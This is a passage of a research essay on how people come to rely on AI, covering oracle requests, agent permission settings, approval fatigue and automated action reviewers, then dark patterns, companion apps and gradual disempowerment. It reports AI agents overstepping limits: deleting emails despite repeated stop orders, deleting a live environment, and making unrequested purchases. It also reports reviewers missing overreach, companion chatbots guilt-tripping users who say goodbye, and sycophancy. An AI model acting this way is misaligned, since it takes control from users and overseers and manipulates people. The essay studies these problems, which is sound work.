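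After seeing a report on their use, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another said they turned to AI for decisions when under stress and went back to working things out for themselves when life was normal.

The report's labels may have influenced these answers. It called the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to see more of the first. The researchers tried not to suggest that either was better and never mentioned possible harms, but fewer donors might have wanted to change if the labels had been "Give me a straight answer" and "Give me more to think about".

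### What leads people to ask for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask AI for judgments they wouldn't ask a person for. They had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to contact a lost friend or accept a job offer. Half knew they were talking to an AI model. The other half thought they were talking to another participant, but it was an AI model playing a human.

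People who knew they were talking to AI made oracle requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for the others. The researchers attribute this partly to how people see AI, which fits their finding that people who described AI in warmer terms made more such requests. But in the first message, which people wrote before getting any reply, the rates were 29.7% and 26.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap appeared mainly in later messages, so it may have had more to do with how the two versions of the model replied than with what people believed about them.

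The second source of evidence is a three-week study that randomly assigned 1,015 people to regularly use one of three chatbots. One affirmed what they thought, one challenged it and a balanced one did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. They also became more common over the three weeks with the affirming chatbot. Because the assignment was random, the way a chatbot replies seems to affect how much judgment people hand over, though only by about one message in 100. The challenging chatbot had as large an effect as the affirming one, perhaps because both kept giving verdicts and people learned to ask for them.

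People who ask for a verdict aren't necessarily swayed by it. In the experiment on personal decisions, people asked for more verdicts when they were told they were talking to an AI than when they were told it was a human, but they changed their minds about as much in both cases. Across all participants, those who asked for at least one verdict changed their minds more than those who asked for none. The answers may have influenced them, or they may have asked because they were already less sure what to do.

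## Delegated authority: how AI agents come to act without asking

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent can act on its own advice, so most products let users set permissions for what it may do without asking. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, a Claude user can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each kind of action. She might always let Claude read her calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Other arrangements take less of her attention.

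| Arrangement | What determines whether the agent asks | When the user learns of an action |
|---|---|---|
| Approval each time | Nothing, because it always asks | Before it happens |
| Standing approval | A rule she set earlier for that kind of action | Afterwards, if she looks |
| Automatic mode | A second AI model, case by case | Beforehand if the model flags it, otherwise afterwards |
| No prompts | Nothing, because it never asks | Afterwards, if she looks |
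| Unprompted tasks | Any of the above, but the agent also picks when to start | Often afterwards |

Suppose Joan's travel tool becomes an agent with access to her email. After approving forty harmless requests, she lets it read messages from airlines without asking. A hotel nearly gives her room away because she hasn't confirmed her arrival, so she lets the agent reply to hotels. Rebooking fees are usually small, so she lets it pay anything under €50. Then she switches on a feature that handles schedule changes automatically. When the airline cancels her midday flight, the agent reads the email, picks the 6 a.m. departure, pays €35 and tells the hotel she'll be early. Joan hates leaving at dawn, and she learns of the change only from the confirmation. Each permission made sense when she gave it, but she never considered what all four would allow together.

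### Actions, choices and what is worth asking about

If Joan tells an AI agent to book the 10:40 flight to Málaga, she delegates an action. If she tells it to find a flight under €200 and book it, she also delegates a choice. If she tells it to arrange the trip and check with her about anything important, she also delegates the decision about when to ask her. She gives up the most control with this last instruction, because the agent can make choices she would have objected to without telling her.

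Programmers who use coding agents mostly decide what to do and let the agent decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to read about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude made the other 30% of the planning decisions, and the average can't show whether users would have wanted to make those themselves.

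In automatic modes, users hand over the decision about when an agent should ask for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such mode for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex needs no approval. A second agent reviewed the other 720, which would once have interrupted the user. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so the user heard about only three actions.

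This works well if the reviewer can tell what the user would object to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of a similar system on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In those cases, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating a vague request to clean something up as permission for a drastic step. Anthropic considers the system a substantial improvement for people who had turned all prompts off, but arguably worse for people who check every action carefully.

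### Approval fatigue

Few people seem to check an agent's permission requests carefully. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because careful users would also accept 93% of requests if that many were fine.

Users' accounts of their own habits are better evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software workers and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people don't like to admit carelessness. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have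 to click something". But 77% checked more carefully when an agent wanted to change or delete something or gain extra privileges, which suggests that many were saving their attention for the requests that could do the most harm.

That only works if users can tell which requests those are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without permission prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do to their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but the script can contain any instructions.

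Tired users may also grant much wider permissions than they need. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any Python program. These users had given up most of their control to stop one kind of harmless interruption.

### Do experienced users supervise less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best evidence on how people's habits change as they gain experience with agents. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and its next stop, and they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people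 with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users may still be supervising Claude, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. This could well be better supervision, because an approval prompt shows one command at a time, while someone following the work can notice that the whole task is heading the wrong way. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, so those users must have understood what Claude was doing. Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

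The figures fit this reading but don't establish it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. Some people may also have wanted fewer prompts all along, since Claude Code asks about every action by default.

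We also can't tell from a count of interruptions whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that weren't interrupted. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge thought people could keep watching a quiet display.

Interrupting an agent also requires enough time and a stop button that works. Wang and colleagues describe a director at Meta who saw an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail inbox. She was supervising it in the way Anthropic describes and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. By the time she had run to her computer and shut it down, more than 200 emails were permanently lost.

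OpenAI's data also show people delegating more. By April 2026, sessions using automatic review processed most of the text in the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May, 26% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. Neither figure measures how closely those people watched the agents' work.

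### Email, travel and shopping

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic saw from its business customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers may not be representative of other users, because they can test an agent's work and often undo it.

Other users often have cruder controls. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June. Most either prompted the user constantly or relied on an automatic reviewer that the user could hardly see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a web browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

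More control might not help much if people approve whatever the agent proposes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action, and another saw only the actions that an AI model passed on, which included all seven of these. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

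| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Extra actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions, but their rules rarely let anything through automatically. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some of the people who set rules later than the other participants. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

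Fatigue can't be the main explanation for these approvals, since people who saw 10 prompts refused no more of the extra actions than people who saw 18. Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 people with standing rules who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome that call. Approving also had no consequences for them, because the money and messages weren't real. But 15 of the 23 who were asked also let the agent read their bank transactions, which the task didn't require. When an agent proposes something that sounds helpful, people seem to judge whether it is reasonable, rather than whether they had wanted it done.

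### Agents that start without a request

A proactive assistant offers help or starts a task before anyone asks. The argument for this is that people often don't ask when they should. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fewer than 10% of people answering surveys used the optional explanations. In the paper's own experiment, 32 people answered factual questions while sensors tracked their mouse movements and tiny changes in their skin's electrical conductance. When the system used these signals to offer an explanation as someone began to struggle, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, while badly timed help was less effective.

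That assistant only explained things, so people could ignore it and lose nothing. An agent with a payment card can also buy things. Wang and colleagues recount how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A proactive agent also needs to distinguish between suggesting and doing, and its user has even less warning because she didn't start the task.

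### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Permissions or decisions that a user hands over for one purpose can also gradually extend to broader activities, without the user granting anything new. Wang and colleagues call this overextension of delegated authority and found it in 44 of their 695 incidents. Joan's €50 limit would be an example if she had set it for one trip and the agent were still spending under it a year later.

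The main example comes from press reports about Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services. In December 2025 an engineer there assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

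Amazon disputed the reports and blamed a misconfigured access role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. That may be right, but the incident is still an example of an agent acting without asking. Amazon had given the access to a person whose changes a colleague was supposed to check, and apparently nobody decided that an agent should be able to use it without that check.

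### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems reinforce each other. Their argument, published in August, runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents make costly and sometimes irreversible mistakes. Neither testing them beforehand nor checking their output afterwards catches all of these, so somebody has to oversee them while they work.
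2. That job falls mostly to the user, who has to judge each step while keeping track of the whole plan. Agents produce more material than she can read, and faster.
3. People in this position get tired, accept suggestions too readily and fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a confident summary.
4. Long use of AI also weakens the skills and critical thinking that oversight requires.
5. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which makes careful oversight rarer still.

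They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the current way of building and deploying agents damages the oversight it relies on.

The claims about workload and fatigue have the most support, including from the software workers who admitted to skimming. The claim about lost skills has less support. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on the small study of brain activity during essay writing, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss. Most of the research is also on people who let a tool do the work, whereas someone who regularly corrects an agent may get enough practice to stay competent. Training on approvals could plausibly make agents harder to oversee, given what happened with sycophancy, but Mitchell and colleagues present this only as a potential feedback loop.

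They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may be an early sign that some are adapting.

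If using agents erodes expertise, the loss would matter most when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, experts let Claude take about 12 actions per message and novices let it take five, so the people who delegated most were also the best equipped to notice a mistake. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of the novices'.

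## Chosen convenience and engineered dependence

Experts who leave most of the work to a coding agent probably know what they are handing over. A defender of AI tools could say the same of most people who come to rely on them. Joan's travel tool, the defender might say, decides more than it used to because she has better things to do than compare flights. On this view, drift is a long series of free choices, and people who call it a loss of control just dislike how others choose to live.

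### The case that drift is choice

The argument has three premises:

1. People have limited time and attention, so they hand over the decisions they care less about and concentrate on the rest.
2. Deciding to delegate is itself an exercise of autonomy. Nobody thinks that a minister who leaves her diary to a secretary has lost control of her life.
3. People can stop using a tool whenever they like, so if they carry on, they must prefer having it.

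If all three are true, anyone who wants to interfere has to explain how they know better than the users. The defender has some support from history. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right, but hardly anyone would give up writing to have a better memory.

The first premise fits a lot of delegation, including Joan's monthly train ticket to her mother's. But it depends on people having worked out which decisions they care about, and Joan never did that with the four permissions that led to a 6 a.m. flight. The saved effort also doesn't always go to something better. When autoplay saves viewers the effort of choosing another video, they often just watch whatever it plays next.

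The second premise is correct in that people can delegate freely. The minister picked her secretary, knows roughly how he works and can overrule him. Someone whose tool took on new decisions through a series of updates may not have chosen to delegate them, and may not know roughly how the tool makes them or be able to overrule it.

### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a way to tell these cases apart. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. One hates his craving and wishes he could act on his desire to abstain instead. The other is happy with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Both take the drug equally often, so an observer who saw only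 their behaviour couldn't tell which of them wanted to have his craving.

Frankfurt also described a third addict, who has no opinion about which of his desires should win. Joan is a bit like him. She neither approves nor disapproves of letting her travel tool decide, because she has never thought about it.

Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He gives the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Odysseus gave up control autonomously, which supports the second premise. But a crew that treated his later pleas as his real preference would have killed him.

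Dworkin had earlier added that a person's approval counts only if they reached it without manipulation or deception. If a companion chatbot tells a lonely man every evening for a year that his friends don't understand him, he may sincerely approve of spending his evenings with it, but the chatbot will have helped produce that approval.

These ideas lead to the test of endorsement on reflection, which is whether a person would approve of their reliance if they understood it and thought it over. The test is easy to misuse, because anyone who dislikes a product can claim that its users would reject it if they thought harder. It is safer to look at what people do when they can restrict themselves, as Odysseus did.

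### Rational addicts and people who want limits

The third premise, that continued use reveals a preference, is stronger than it sounds, because it can even accommodate addiction. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a theory in which addicts plan ahead. In a simple version, a person's habit develops like this:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *d*)*S*ₜ + *c*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is how much she uses the product in period *t*, *S*ₜ is the strength of her habit, and *d* is the share of the habit that fades each period. A stronger habit makes further use more attractive. She knows all this and chooses the pattern of use that gives her the most satisfaction over her lifetime. She may end up addicted and unhappy, but she expects she would be unhappier if somebody stopped her.

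Other economists think that many people plan well but don't stick to the plan. In the usual model, a person multiplies everything that will happen later by a number *β* below 1, so the present gets extra weight. Suppose watching another half hour of clips at midnight gives Joan 6 units of enjoyment, followed by 8 units of discomfort from tiredness the next day. If *β* is 0.7, at midnight she counts the tiredness as 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is less than 6, so she keeps watching. At noon, both the clips and the tiredness are in the future, so she compares 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 with 5.6 and wants to stop at midnight. A rational addict, whose *β* is 1, would compare 6 with 8 at both times and go to bed.

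Both theories allow for strong habits, so a strong habit doesn't show which is right. But a rational addict has no use for a device that restricts her later choices, whereas Joan at noon would want one. Becker and Murphy's theory also predicts that people will cut back in advance if they know the product will soon cost more, because a weaker habit will then be easier to live with.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that tested both predictions on roughly 2,000 American adults. It covered their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Some participants learned three weeks ahead that they would earn $50 for every hour by which they reduced their average daily use over a three-week period. While the offer lasted, they used these apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the comparison group. They still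 used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after it ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The apps were therefore habit-forming, but participants did little to weaken the habit before the offer began, whereas rational addicts would have cut back in advance.

Other participants could set their own daily time limits for each app. Even though nobody paid them to do so, they used the apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day over 12 weeks. People also tended to underestimate their future use, which suggests that some didn't realize how much they needed the limits.

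Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much people would use the apps without self-control problems, and concluded that these problems cause 31% of use. This is higher than the 16% partly because it includes habits built up through earlier lapses. It also depends on the model's assumptions. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during the first year of the pandemic, and some may have set limits because the researchers seemed to expect it. The apps studied did not include TikTok.

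Even so, if the estimate is about right, more than two thirds of the time people spend on these apps has nothing to do with weak self-control, and critics shouldn't call it compulsion. But defenders would have to accept that someone who uses the apps for two and a half hours a day loses about 45 minutes of that to a habit she would rather not have. The estimate is also an average, and the heaviest users may include both people who are happy with their use and people who are desperate to stop.

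### Users who wish the product didn't exist

A person can have perfect self-control and still use something she wishes would disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with US college students. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would pay, or want to be paid, for the researchers to get most students at their university, including themselves, to deactivate. Some of the answers had real consequences, so students had a reason to be honest. The table gives the average answers from the 2023 version of the paper.

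| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| What people without an account would pay for the others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The average user's valuation of $59 a month, in the first row, includes the cost of missing out while everyone else is on the app. The app itself creates that cost, but a company could still cite the full $59 as what its product is worth to the average user. When the researchers excluded that cost, the average user would have paid to be rid of the app. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), calls this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

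These students stayed on TikTok because they preferred it to being left out. That preference is real, but the defender needs to show that they prefer a world with TikTok to a world without it. However, the question about everyone leaving was unfamiliar, and some students may have answered partly out of a general dislike of social media. Going four weeks without an app also differs from never having had it, and older adults with scattered friends might feel much less pressure to join.

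### Dark patterns, streaks and stored memories

Some designs make leaving harder or saying yes easier in ways users would object to if they noticed. The British designer Harry Brignull named these "dark patterns" in 2010. One example is a bright "accept" button beside a faint "decline" button. Another is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well dark patterns work in an experiment published in 2021. They offered nearly 2,000 Americans an identity protection service of doubtful value. When people could simply accept or decline, 11% accepted. With mild dark patterns, such as a choice between "accept and continue" and "other options", 26% accepted. With aggressive ones, which made people click through several screens to refuse, 42% accepted. The service was the same for everyone, so most of the people who accepted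 under the aggressive patterns would probably have declined if given the simple choice.

Infinite scroll is less blatant. When a page ends, the reader has a moment to decide whether to load another. With an endless feed, as with autoplay, the reader keeps going unless they decide to stop.

Streaks, such as Snapchat's count of consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, use people's dislike of losing what they have. A teenager with a 200-day streak may send a photo of the ceiling just to keep it going. But someone learning Spanish might choose to put that pressure on herself because it gets her to practise on days when she doesn't feel like it. The same feature can therefore serve a person's plans or the company's.

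A chatbot's memory creates a different kind of lock-in. Suppose Joan has talked to one chatbot for two years, and it remembers her allergies, her sister's divorce and how she likes her emails. A rival would save her ten minutes a week, but explaining everything again would take her ten hours. She would need 60 weeks to get that time back, so she stays with the worse chatbot. Nobody has tricked her, and the stored memories are useful. But each conversation makes switching take longer, and she never had to decide whether she wanted that.

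### Companion apps when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by the business researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examines how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model pose as a human user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They recorded the chatbot's reply and repeated the test 200 times for each app.

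When users said goodbye, about two in five of the companion apps' replies used one of six manipulative tactics. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. In a few, the companion described physically holding the user back. One of the six apps, the wellness app Flourish, used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently be built without them.

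A language model can't feel guilty, so the researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies to a goodbye increased people's subsequent activity in the chat by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Some of the extra messages were complaints about the reply, which a company that counted messages would record as engagement. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. Participants chatted briefly with a companion they had just met. Someone with a long attachment might find a guilt-inducing reply much harder to ignore, or might be used to it.

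In a longer trial of an ordinary chatbot, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and asked them to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those who discussed personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among people who used it a lot.

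People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, a result that made headlines. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial is a poor guide to people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot.

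Some people endorse such attachments. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some said losing it felt like losing a friend. Their attachment was clearly sincere, but by Dworkin's standard that doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI had found a few months earlier that GPT-4o was flattering its users.

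### How a metric can engineer dependence without intent

De Freitas and colleagues couldn't see inside the companies, so they don't know whether anyone wrote the manipulative goodbyes on purpose. Repeated testing could produce them without anyone intending it. A company could have a language model write 50 possible replies to "good night", show each to a random group of users, keep the five that lead to the most further messages, and have the model write 50 more like those. After a few rounds, the most successful reply might be "Already? I was about to tell you something." That reply exploits users' curiosity, even though the employees only decided to select replies by how many messages followed.

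Training on user approval can also produce sycophancy without anyone involved wanting to manipulate users. Intent is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has engineered dependence, though it matters more for blame. A company that knows from its own research why users stay is making a decision if it leaves the system as it is.

### What courts and regulators have decided

Lawsuits and investigations over addictive design peaked in 2026, but they resolved less than the headlines suggested. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a 20-year-old woman, known as K.G.M., through addictive design. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026) reports that hers was the first such case in the United States to reach a verdict, and that the companies were ordered to pay $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost,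 *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026). On 24 March, a New Mexico jury had also found against Meta in the state's child safety case. A campaigner quoted in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) called that verdict historic.

The Los Angeles case was meant to be the first of several to test how juries respond to such claims, and more than 3,000 similar cases were waiting. But the next plaintiff settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap in July and dropped her case against Meta. Two more teenagers had settled with all four companies by 2 November. A settlement sets no precedent and is not an admission of liability. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, because it is hard for a plaintiff to prove that a particular feature caused her harm. But he said they don't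 trust juries to accept such a subtle argument.

The largest case also ended in a settlement. In August, less than ten days into a trial in California, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Texas got more than $1 billion in a separate deal, JURIST reports in *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says the changes for teenagers include a default limit of 120 minutes a day across Instagram and Facebook, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and prompts that offer to turn off autoplay and the personalized feed.

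About $5 billion of the money depends on the states getting Meta's competitors to make similar commitments. This makes some sense, since a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open TikTok. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its rivals. TikTok's September settlement with Alabama has a similar clause. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

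In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, so regulators don't have to prove that anyone meant to hook users. The European Commission has issued four relevant sets of findings, all of them preliminary:

- In February, it found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalized feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) adds that TikTok's screen time tools are too easy to dismiss.
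- In July, it issued findings on TikTok's protection of minors, as Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes.
- The same month, it reached similar conclusions about the design of Instagram and Facebook. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) suggests that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default.
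- In November, it found that TikTok's feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness or body image. Regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

TikTok rejects the findings against it. Both companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the case against Meta contestable. On 30 November, the Commission made some commitments by Meta binding, but they cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, not addictive design.

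### Five tests and four tools

Judges and regulators need rules that work for millions of people, but five narrower questions can help assess one person's reliance on one tool. The table applies them to a driver's satnav, autoplay on a video app, Joan's chatbot and Amir's voice assistant, which he relies on to write, make calls and control his home because he can't use his hands. The answers are judgments about a typical case.

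| Test | Satnav | Autoplay | Memory-keeping chatbot | Amir's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user understand the reliance? | Mostly, though she may not notice her sense of direction fading | Mostly, though she may underestimate how long she'll watch | Partly, because she can't easily tell how its memories affect its answers | Yes, from daily experience |
| Does the user regret it? | Rarely | Often, the next morning | Sometimes | Rarely |
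| What would leaving cost? | Little in a city with signs | Almost nothing | More every month | A great deal |
| Does the designer gain from the user's weakness? | Hardly | Yes, if longer viewing brings in more advertising money | Yes, if it profits from flattery or from her reluctance to start again | Hardly, unless it raises the price because he can't leave |
| Would the user endorse it on reflection? | Usually | One more episode perhaps, but not four | Yes for emails, less clearly for a quarrel with her sister | Yes |

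How hard a tool is to give up doesn't by itself show whether relying on it is troubling. Amir would lose far more than any of the others by giving up his assistant, yet his reliance is the least troubling because the assistant lets him carry out his own decisions. Autoplay takes almost no effort to switch off, but many people who regret it never do so. The difficulty of leaving still matters to Amir because he can do little if the company doubles the price or drops a feature he needs.

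Regret can also be misleading, because people don't regret a harm they haven't noticed. Claude users who had adopted a false belief still gave their conversations above-average ratings. A lack of regret is reassuring only if the person also passes the test of understanding. People can regret a habit because of how it is labeled, which may be true of some of the chatbot users who wanted to rely on AI less after seeing a report on their habits.

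The last two tests give different results for the Spanish learner's streak. The company profits from a weakness, her dislike of losing the streak, but she would endorse the arrangement because it helps her learn Spanish. If she starts doing the easiest lesson at midnight just to save the streak, the company still profits but she no longer learns much, and she might not notice for months.

When the tests disagree, the user's endorsement on reflection should count most, because it is the most direct test of whether she is living as she wants to. But it is also the hardest to observe and the easiest for a critic or a company to fake. When nobody can ask her, a design that profits from her weakness is a good reason for suspicion, and whether she keeps a limit she is offered is better evidence than another month of use.

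## Whether individual dependence adds up to collective loss of control

A person can be happy with every tool she relies on and still dislike what happens when millions of people rely on the same ones. Some researchers fear that people could lose the ability to steer the economy, culture and government together, even though no one gave it up deliberately. One argument from individual reliance to that outcome runs as follows:

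1. Many people hand similar decisions to AI.
2. The outputs reflect the aims and biases of a few AI systems and their providers, as well as those of the users.
3. The resulting choices are therefore correlated, and they feed into markets, culture and politics.
4. Lost skills and high exit costs make it hard for people to stop.
5. People's joint ability to steer institutions therefore declines.

### Gradual disempowerment

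The best-known version of this worry is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over the roles that gave them influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them openly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. A company needs workers and customers, and even a dictator needs soldiers willing to follow orders. If AI can do the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

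The nearest existing example is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar revenue instead of its citizens' taxes and so has less need to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because companies that insist on close human oversight could lose to companies that don't. They also doubt that one institution can protect people from another. For example, if the state pays an income to everyone whose job AI has taken, those people can still pay rent, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. In a milder outcome, people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, and in the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food.

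The paper makes few claims about individual users and has no data on them. Its argument doesn't require anyone to be addicted, deceived or unskilled. It could hold even if each person and company followed their own incentives and each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Experiments on skill loss or slanted writing assistants are therefore much more relevant to the five premises than to gradual disempowerment. People who never became dependent on AI could still lose influence once employers and governments stopped needing them. Individual dependence also doesn't necessarily remove political power, since people who rely on a phone for directions can still vote out a government.

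### Human-AI teams

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose a link between individual AI use and collective loss of control. They expect people to have to compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant before they have to compete with autonomous AI agents. Teams that express human values less well could still win if they get more done. More and more of the important work would then depart from what people value, even with a human on every team.

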